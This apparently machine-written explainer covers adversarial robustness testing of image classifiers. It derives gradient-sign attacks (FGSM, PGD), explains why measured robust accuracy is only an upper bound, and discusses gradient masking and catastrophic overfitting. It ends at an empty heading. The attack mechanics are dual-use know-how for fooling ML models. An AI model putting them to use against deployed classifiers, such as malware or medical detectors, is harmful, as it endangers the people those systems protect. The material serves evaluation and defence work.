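# Why Standard Adversarial Robustness Tests Understate Vulnerability, and What Gradient-Sign Attacks Reveal

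## What a robustness test measures, and which way it errs

An adversarial robustness test measures how often a machine-learning model still gives the right answer after someone has slightly altered its input to make it go wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The input is usually an image. For example, a person sees the same cat in the original and the altered copy, but the model labels the copy a truck. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the problem to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013, two research groups independently found an efficient way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

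For each of perhaps a thousand inputs, a program called an attack searches for a small change that makes the model fail. The tester then reports the model's robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly. Any failure the attack finds is real, but the attack can miss some, so the test errs only by making the model look safer than it is.

### The model, its loss and its gradient

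A classifier takes an input x, gives every possible label a score, and predicts the label with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, x is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel of a 32-by-32 grid. Each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Image files store these values in steps of 1/255, and researchers often measure changes to an image in those steps.

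The loss is a single number for how wrong the model is on one input. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. It is near zero when the model is confidently right and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, showing how fast the loss changes as that value increases slightly. An attacker uses these slopes to change the pixels so that the loss rises, leaving the model's internal weights fixed. Training instead uses the slopes for the weights and adjusts them so that the loss falls.

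Computing that gradient requires access to the model's internals. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. If the model returns confidence scores, black-box attackers can estimate the gradient from many queries. If it returns only a label, they can search along the boundary between two labels. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend white-box testing in their guidelines for testers, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker will learn how a defense works. A model that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but one tested only against less informed attackers may still fail against those who know more.

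### What the attacker may change

The threat model states the limits on the attacker, including what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker may change and by how much. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for example, gains only if the detector labels a malicious file harmless. Without stated limits, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker who may change anything can always succeed by replacing the cat in an image with a truck.

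For images, the limit is usually a number, the perturbation budget ε, and one of four norms for measuring the size of a change. The table gives the size of two alterations to a CIFAR-10 image under each norm, one with a faint shift of 8/255 in every colour value and one with a single colour value changed from 0 to 1. The last column gives the customary limits for AutoAttack that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) list in *Adversarial Frontiers*. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks and the common standard for image classifiers.

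| Norm | What it measures | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One value pushed from 0 to 1 | Customary limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values changed | 3,072 | 1 | none |
| ℓ1 | the sum of all the changes | 96.4 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 1.74 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 8/255 (0.031) | 1 | 8/255 |

The faint shift is just within the ℓ∞ limit but far outside the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, while the single bright speck is within the ℓ1 limit only. "Robust at ε" therefore has no meaning unless the tester specifies the norm.

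Real attackers don't keep their changes within a norm limit. NIST cites a study in which researchers picked 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization. Carlini and colleagues concede in their guidelines that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails under a small, well-defined change will almost certainly also fail when changes are less restricted.

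### Why any attack gives only an upper bound

Let d\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify x, or zero if the model already gets x wrong. The true robust accuracy at ε is then

(number of inputs with d\*(x) > ε) ÷ (number of inputs).

An attack that looks for small changes returns one of size d(x), and the tester can run the model to confirm that this change causes an error. Since d\*(x) is the size of the smallest change that causes an error, d(x) is at least as large as d\*(x). Every input whose true distance exceeds ε therefore also has a measured distance above ε, but some inputs with a measured distance above ε may have a true distance of ε or less. So the measured share of inputs above ε is at least as large as the true share.

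Take five inputs and ε = 8, in units of 1/255 of the pixel range.

| Input | True smallest change | Change the attack finds | Truly robust at 8? | Counted as robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | no | yes |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | no | no |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | yes | yes |

Measured robust accuracy is 60%, and true robust accuracy is 40%. The attack overshoots on all five inputs, but only input 2 distorts the result, because only there do the true and the found distance lie on opposite sides of 8. Input 4 has a larger overshoot and does no harm. At ε = 13 the same attack would report 40% for a model whose true robust accuracy is zero, so the error at one budget gives no guide to the error at another. (A robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε, shows the whole range.)

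Many attacks, including AutoAttack, search within the limit and report only success or failure, not a distance. The same argument applies to them. Anyone can check a success, but after a failure the input may be robust or may resemble input 2.

"Robust accuracy" depends on the attack used to measure it, although the name suggests a property of the model alone. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the term became popular as a name for accuracy under one particular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD) with a fixed number of steps. PGD repeats small gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each one.

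A test can also underestimate robustness, either because a bug in its code lets changes exceed ε or because the sampled images happen to be unusually vulnerable. With 1,000 images, chance moves a result near 50% by a point or two in either direction. Testing more images reduces this sampling error, but not the error from adversarial examples the attack misses.

Measuring the overshoot requires knowing d\*(x). Exact methods can find it for very small networks, but Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that these methods do not scale to large ones. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits. They attacked ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels. They then ran a verifier, a program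 that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one, and narrowed the distance step by step. Under ℓ∞, the verifier finished in 38 of the 90 cases. The attack's average distance in those cases was 0.042, compared with a proven minimum of 0.038, an average gap of about 12%.

At ε = 8, a uniform gap of that size would misplace only inputs whose true distance lies between about 7.1 and 8. But in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the best change the attack had found, and a 40% gap misplaces inputs with true distances from 4.8 to 8. These large gaps arose because the search had set off in a poor direction and settled on a local minimum. When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others.

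Stronger searches get closer to the exact distance. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), a pool of strong attacks came within about 4% of it on average for handwritten digits and about 2% for CIFAR-10. For 99% of the CIFAR-10 images, the difference was less than 1/255. A well-run test can therefore be very accurate when the model doesn't obstruct the search. However, these comparisons cover only networks that an exact solver can handle, and they provide little evidence about weak attacks or models that do obstruct the search. In those cases, the overestimate can be substantial, according to *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026). Only a mathematical proof about the model, called a certificate, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

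### Three different budgets

Testers use "budget" to mean the size of the change to the input, the amount of computation, or the number of attempts. A standard evaluation fixes all three, and fixing each one has very different consequences.

The perturbation budget ε is part of the threat model. Under ℓ∞, it is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Raising ε changes what the test measures, because it assumes a stronger attacker.

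The compute budget is the number of passes through the model that an attack may use. Scionis and colleagues count each forward pass, which produces a prediction, and each backward pass, which produces a gradient, as one query. A typical gradient attack therefore uses 1,000 queries in 500 steps. Raising this budget makes the test more accurate without changing what it measures. It can lower the measured robust accuracy but not raise it, provided that the tester keeps the best result found so far.

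A limit on computation usually reflects how long the tester was willing to run the attack, not what an attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues observe that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. The exception is a black-box attacker whose queries the model's owner can count and cut off.

AutoAttack's computational settings are preset, so results from different laboratories are comparable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits AutoAttack's popularity partly to these fixed settings. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The number of queries still varies by model. In Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests of 13 models, it ranged from 192 for a model with no robust accuracy left to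 6,691 for one that kept 67.8%.

Testers with limited hardware cut the settings further. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped one of the four attacks, tested a quarter of the images and reduced the steps from 100 to 40. It argued that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early, but acknowledged that the shorter test would miss some borderline ones. Testing fewer images adds noise in both directions if they are a random sample, while taking fewer steps raises the measured robustness.

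The number of attempts is how many times the search starts on the same input, each time from a different random point or toward a different wrong label. AutoAttack also presets this number. Scionis and colleagues gave their attacks up to five extra random starts and nine target labels, and let an algorithm decide how to divide 12,000 queries among them. Under ℓ∞, one of the chosen attacks received 700 queries for its first run and 3,600 for its restarts. The same amount of computation can therefore go to one long search or several short ones, and the choice affects the test's result.

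The evidence on restarts is mixed. Croce and Hein found that adding restarts kept improving their attack. In the verification experiment on digits, Carlini and colleagues reported that a random step before the search helped little, but a small step toward the known minimum led straight to it. The two studies used different attacks and networks, and restarts help only if one of the starting points leads to a better solution.

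Tests of language models usually have no ε. A standard evaluation there fixes the set of prompts or the number of queries.

A test with few queries can therefore justify rejecting a model but not approving it. Scionis and colleagues compare a new defense after 4,000 queries with an established one after 12,000. If the new defense already scores lower at every ε, they discard it, because more queries could only lower its score further. This is sound as a comparison with the established defense's measured score, but that score is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it.

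### What gradient-sign attacks reveal and what they hide

A gradient-sign attack moves every input value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient for that value. Its simplest form, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this once, using one gradient computation per input. It exposes failures that checks requiring less computation miss.

Accuracy on unaltered data is a poor check of robustness because a model can score highly without having learned features that survive a small change, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) points out. Random noise is a better check, but still a poor one. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Using the gradient avoids this reliance on chance, because the gradient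 shows which way to change each input value.

FGSM's inventors designed it to show how neural networks respond to small changes, not to measure robustness. Many defenses stop it almost completely. Some do so through gradient masking, in which the gradient near an input no longer points toward nearby adversarial examples. Training a model on weak adversarial examples can cause this by accident. The model then resists FGSM's single step, but a longer search within the same ε still finds adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore accept FGSM as one component of a test, but never as the only attack.

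An FGSM test is more informative when the attack succeeds than when it fails. Suppose a model classifies 100 unaltered images correctly. If FGSM makes the model misclassify 70 of them, its true robust accuracy on those images is at most 30%, and no later test can raise that upper bound. If FGSM succeeds on only two, the upper bound is 98%, but the true robust accuracy could still be zero.

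## How a gradient-sign attack works

FGSM needs only one gradient because it treats the loss as linear near the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived the attack from this assumption in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that neural networks behave almost linearly, so an attack that is optimal against a linear model should also work against a network.

### From the gradient to the sign step

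Write g for the gradient of the loss L at the input x, with one slope gᵢ for each of the n input values, and δ for the change to the input. For a small change,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore make each product gᵢδᵢ as large as possible on its own. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. In both cases the product equals ε|gᵢ|. The whole step is

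δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted gain in loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm.

The size of the sign step does not depend on how steep each slope is. For three input values with slopes 3, −1 and 0.5, and ε = 0.1, the sign step changes the values by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, for a predicted gain of 0.45. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled to the same limit, changes them by 0.1, −0.033 and 0.017. Its predicted gain is only 0.34 because it changes the second and third values by much less than the limit allows. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes, so the proportional step gives the largest predicted gain. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists that variant as the Fast Gradient L₂ method.

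After the step, the program clips every colour value to the range from 0 to 1, runs the model on the changed image and checks the predicted label. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label instead and steps in the opposite direction to lower it.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose a linear model separates two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Its score is a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 input values plus a constant, and a positive score means the correct label. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314.

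The sign step moves every value against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.0314, or 0.000314, but all 3,072 moves together lower it by about 0.96.

Random noise of the same size as the attack moves each value up or down independently, with equal probability. Roughly half the moves raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.000314 × √3,072, or about 0.017.

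The noise would have to deviate by almost 29 standard deviations to change the label of an image with a score of 0.5, so a tester will never see it happen. The sign step changes the label by lowering the same image's score to −0.46.

The attack's shift is about 55 times the typical shift from noise, and 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072, the number of input values. With n input values, the ratio is √n, because moves that agree add up in proportion to n, while independent random moves add up only in proportion to √n. The ImageNet model in Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, has 268,203 input values, so its ratio would be about 518. These figures assume weights of equal size. If a few weights dominate, the ratio is smaller, and if only one weight matters, it is 1.

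For a linear model, the straight-line approximation is exact. In the example, the score falls by 30.72 for each unit of ε, so it reaches zero at ε = 0.0163, or about 4.2/255. No smaller ℓ∞ change can alter the label, ignoring pixels that are already fully dark or bright. An FGSM test therefore gives a linear model's true robust accuracy.

The attacker doesn't need to know all the signs. In the example, an attacker who knows 30% of them and guesses the rest still lowers the score by 0.29 on average. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran a similar test on three ordinary networks, with 1,000 images each. Getting the signs right for the 30% of input values with the steepest slopes was enough to produce an error rate of about 70%.

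This tolerance helps attackers who can't compute gradients. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's own attack, SignHunter, starts with a random guess at all the signs. It flips a large block of them, keeps the flip if the loss rises, and repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. For a CIFAR-10 image, 8,192 queries guarantee a result at least as good as FGSM's if the measured changes in loss approximate the slopes well. In practice SignHunter needs far fewer queries, averaging 12 against a standard model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

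### What FGSM did to the models of 2014

The original tests covered several kinds of model. In the table, confidence is the average probability that the model gave to its wrong answers.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
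| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial-basis-function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% on the unaltered digits. A maxout network consists of linear pieces, while a radial-basis-function network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The radial-basis-function network also misclassified more than half the altered images, but with almost no confidence in its wrong answers, which fits the argument that linearity causes the vulnerability.

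The ε of 0.25 used on MNIST is about eight times the 8/255 customary for CIFAR-10, and later MNIST tests used a slightly higher value, 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues justified 0.25 by arguing that MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, but on data rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the figure is hard to compare with later ones. For ImageNet they showed a single photograph that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, misclassified at ε = 0.007.

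A maxout network trained on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, the error was 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. Training on noise was less effective because, as in the linear example, random noise almost never points in the damaging direction. The 17.9% was measured only against FGSM, so the network's true robust accuracy may have been well below 82.1%.

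### PGD, step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the many-step version of the attack the usual yardstick. Its update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)),

where xₜ is the image after t steps, gₜ is the gradient of the loss at that image, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. A full run goes as follows.

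1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to each input value, so that the search starts somewhere inside the allowed region and not at the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the sign of its slope.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and clip to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
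6. Start again from a new random point, as often as the compute budget allows. The input counts as robust only if every run fails.

For example, suppose a colour value is originally 100 in units of 1/255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The random start moves it to 103. Three upward steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns 109 to 108, the maximum allowed. If the slope then turns negative, the next step takes the value to 106. FGSM would have moved it straight from 100 to 108 or 92, with no later step to correct the choice.

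Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on CIFAR-10, in the same units, with 7 steps for training and 20 for their hardest test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* sets α to a quarter of ε and runs 20 steps from each of three random starts.

PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its step size is too small. No value can move farther than the number of steps times α, so if this product is less than ε, a search that starts from the original input never reaches the edge of the allowed region. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained income classifiers with ten steps of 0.01 under a nominal limit of 0.3, and they note that the search could cover only 0.10. For their final tests they used steps of ε/5, so that ten steps span the full width from −ε to +ε.

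Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into the same problem in a test of security software. They attacked small neural networks at limits (ε) up to 0.30 and averaged the accuracy over that range. PGD, supposedly the stronger attack, did less damage than FGSM. Average accuracy was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM on phishing links, and 0.733 and 0.692 on network intrusions. Their PGD also took ten steps of 0.01, so at the largest limit FGSM moved each value three times as far. They varied the step size and found that it had caused the anomaly.

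A step size α that covers the distance can still be a poor choice. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) describes repeated sign steps without restarts as highly sensitive to α and proposes drawing it at random. Some later attacks adjust α automatically.

### Where the straight line fails

On a curved loss, the slopes change as the image changes, and FGSM uses only the slopes at the starting point. Two input values are enough to show the effect. Let a and b be the changes to them, in units of 1/255, and let the change in loss be

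(3a + b − ab) / 100.

At the original image, both slopes are positive, 0.03 for a and 0.01 for b, so FGSM with ε = 8 raises both values by 8. If the slopes stayed constant, the loss would rise by 8 × 0.04, or 0.32. It actually changes by (24 + 8 − 64)/100, or −0.32, so the attack leaves the model more confident in the right answer.

PGD with α = 2 begins in the same direction but then turns. This run starts from the original image to keep the arithmetic simple.

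| Step | a | b | Change in loss | Slope for a here | Slope for b here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.12 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 6 | −2 | 0.28 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | 0.52 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 8 | −6 | 0.66 | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 8 | −8 | 0.80 | | |

After one step, the slope for b has changed sign because it depends on a. From step 4 on, the projection holds a at 8 while b keeps falling. The final gain of 0.80 is the largest possible within the limit.

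At a small enough ε, FGSM's step would have been the best one. As long as a stays below 1, the slope for b stays positive, so the best move is to raise both values. Mądry and colleagues found that in real networks, too, the loss at small ε was often close enough to linear that FGSM found adversarial examples near those that PGD found.

Measurements on trained networks confirm that the slopes change along the way. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compared the gradient's direction from one PGD step to the next, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for a clothing classifier trained against attacks at ε = 0.1, but only 0.20 for one trained at ε = 0.2. In the second classifier, one small step typically turned the gradient most of the way to a right angle.

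Results on ImageNet support the same conclusion. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32. If the model were linear, this sixteenfold increase in ε would have shifted the score sixteen times as far, and the error rate would have climbed toward 100%.

All this counts against the original explanation of adversarial examples, at least in its simple form. Goodfellow and colleagues had supported it with a plot for one MNIST image, in which the scores for the ten digits were piecewise linear along the sign direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where such linear pieces begin and end. An image and its FGSM example usually lay on different pieces, and the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.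 But FGSM can succeed even if the scores don't change linearly along the step, as long as the loss is high enough where the step ends.

### FGSM and PGD on the same model

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a small teaching study, tested both attacks on one ordinary MNIST network, which classified 98.63% of the unaltered test images correctly. The PGD attack took 20 steps of size 0.01 from a random start.

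| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

FGSM and PGD give nearly the same results at both ends of the table. At ε = 0.02, the loss is probably close to linear, and few images fail under either attack. At ε = 0.30, almost every image fails under both. Between these values, FGSM misses many vulnerable images. At ε = 0.15, at least 46% of the images that survive FGSM fail under PGD.

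The PGD column probably overstates robustness as well. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.20, but at ε = 0.15 the allowed region is 0.30 wide, so a value that starts near one edge can't reach the other. Hummel and colleagues repeated the attack at that limit from five random starts and got accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. This shows that average accuracy is stable across runs, but not how much restarts would strengthen the attack. If different images fail in different runs, counting an image as robust only when it is classified correctly in all five would give a lower figure.

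On ordinary networks at a large ε, FGSM often leaves few correct predictions for PGD to overturn. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced an MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a stronger attack could have lowered it by at most another 6.4 points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports that an ordinary clothing classifier misclassified all 10,000 test images under PGD at ε = 0.1. In a separate run that recorded each step, failures peaked at the first update, a move of only 0.025 from the random start.

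The comparison matters more for networks trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD examples to train one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, then tested them as follows. The third column gives the number of gradient computations per image.

| Network | Attack | Gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | none | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
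| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps from 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps from 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | none | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowers accuracy about three quarters as much as the strongest PGD run does. On MNIST, it lowers accuracy about a third as much, by 3.2 points compared with 9.5. Networks with masked gradients can resist FGSM and still fail completely under PGD.

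Mądry and colleagues proved that FGSM can miss most of a model's vulnerability. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. But an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so it must be wrong about every image from the other classes. With ten equally common classes, its true robust accuracy is at most 10%.

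To test whether PGD itself misses much, they also ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from each data set. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only the gradient would do much better. Their MNIST results are a reason for some caution, because going from one start to 20 lowered the accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. For some images, then, even a small difference in the final loss decides whether the label changes.

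PGD's advantage applies to the model whose gradients it uses. An attacker without access to the target can build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they transfer to the target. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) tested this on malware detectors, using a neural network as the substitute and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, as the target. FGSM transferred better at every ε. Its best success rate was 52.89%, against 45.19% for PGD. PGD's changes were about 21% smaller on average, which may account for part of the difference.

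In the transfer tests of Mądry and colleagues, whether PGD or FGSM did more damage depended on the substitute model. When the substitute was a separately trained copy of the CIFAR-10 target, PGD reduced the target's accuracy to 64.2% and FGSM reduced it to 67.0%. On MNIST, with a substitute of a different architecture, FGSM did slightly more damage, leaving 95.4% accuracy compared with 96.4% for PGD.

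### One-step tests in 2026

Researchers still use one-step attacks as their main or only gradient test, particularly in medicine. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) attacked 150 diagnostic images with the fast gradient method, a general form of FGSM, at 15 values of ε from 0 to 0.3. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applied the same method to models that look for targets in CT scans, and found that invisible changes of 0.01 caused errors. These results are sound evidence that the models are fragile. But both papers also used one-step attacks to judge defenses, and an improvement on those tests may mean only that the defense stops one-step attacks.

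*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) added a ten-step PGD attack and warned that even the two together were not a comprehensive assessment.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) includes a one-step test, FGSM, in a formal audit. AI agents receive a model that predicts breast cancer or death in intensive care, follow written instructions for four tests, and combine the results into a security score out of 100. FGSM robustness carries the most weight, at 35%. The other tests check whether an outsider can tell whose records were in the training data (25%), how accurate the predicted probabilities are (20%), and how many steps toward a patient of the opposite class it takes to change the prediction (20%).

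Four of the six models in the audit consist of decision trees, which have no usable gradient, so the agent fits a logistic regression to 30% of the training data and uses that model's gradient instead. It then measures the change in AUROC on 100 test patients. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The FGSM score is 1 minus the fall in AUROC.

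An undefended logistic regression for breast cancer scored 0.004, which means that the attack almost completely reversed a nearly perfect ranking. A perfect model that the attack reduced to guessing would score 0.5 by the same formula, although Eniolade describes such a model as scoring near 0.

Two models trained on FGSM examples scored a perfect 1.0. Both were built with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. Eniolade suggests that either the training worked or the logistic regression never produced a damaging direction, so its changes were effectively noise. The audit can't show which explanation is right, but results from Rajhans and Khawarev make the second plausible. On an XGBoost phishing detector, an attack that estimated gradients left average accuracy at 0.98, while Square Attack's random search reduced it to 0.36.

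Two of the three AI systems in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, earned full marks in all 18 of their runs. The scoring measures agreement with reference values, so full marks show that the agents can carry out this audit but not whether the audit finds the failures that matter.

The uncertainty about FGSM could change an audit's rating. The XGBoost model for breast cancer scored 90.41 overall, and any score of 80 or more is rated "production". If a stronger attack lowered its FGSM score from 1.0 to below about 0.70 and the other three test scores stayed the same, the model's rating would drop to "conditional".

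## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either the model has none within ε or the attack followed a gradient that didn't lead to one. Both explanations are consistent with the perfect FGSM scores of the two XGBoost models in Eniolade's audit. In the second case, the model has gradient masking, and a better attack will lower its robust accuracy, sometimes to zero. Testers can often detect gradient masking by looking for results that a working attack could not produce.

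### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking often arises by accident in models trained on FGSM examples. Researchers use these examples to save computation, because adversarial training with PGD repeats a multi-step attack for every batch of images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got one-step training to work but found that many versions of it fail abruptly. In this failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting, the model overfits to the attack rather than to the images, and accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images. In a CIFAR-10 run from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM jumped around the 13th epoch (pass through the training data), just as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed, so anyone testing only with FGSM would have seen an improvement.

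One-step training lowers the loss at a single altered image, the one FGSM produces. A network can achieve this by becoming robust throughout the allowed region, or by bending the loss so that the gradient at the original image points to a harmless spot, as in the earlier example with two input values. The training loss includes no other point in the region, so it can be equally low in both cases.

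Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured the bending by comparing gradients at nearby points, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. It also fell in a network with only one convolutional layer. Setting a single filter of that network to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

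Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the event more closely by training a standard network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saving its weights every 100 batches. The table compares the last healthy copy with the next one.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
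| Agreement between FGSM and PGD directions (1 = identical) | 0.82 | 0.00 |

After the collapse, robust accuracy measured with three PGD steps of 2/255 was 86%. These steps total 6/255, which is less than ε, so a short multi-step attack can be nearly as misleading as FGSM. The agreement between the two directions declined over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy fell, but measurements taken once per epoch missed this warning.

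Pan also investigated why training doesn't repair the damage. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout, so Pan mixed it with the current weights in varying proportions and tested each mixture. Between the average and the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Because the loss changed so little, minimizing it gave the weights almost no push back toward the average.

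In a more elaborate one-step method, Pan reset the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, compared with two of four without the resets. Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The resets fail for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts too.

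Researchers disagree about the cause. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute it to the smallest slopes, which the sign step enlarges to the full ε, so they set those slopes to zero before each step. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapsed model to one with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers particular predictions, but say the field still lacks a systematic explanation.

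The collapse is easier to detect than to explain. Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopped when it fell. In the benchmark results that Pan cites, researchers keep the weights with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. Plain FGSM training then reaches 37.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.3% for basic PGD training, so a model trained on one-step examples can be truly robust if its weights are saved before the collapse. The check failed in one of Pan's runs, where PGD accuracy stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images collapsed.

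### Obfuscated gradients and their remedies

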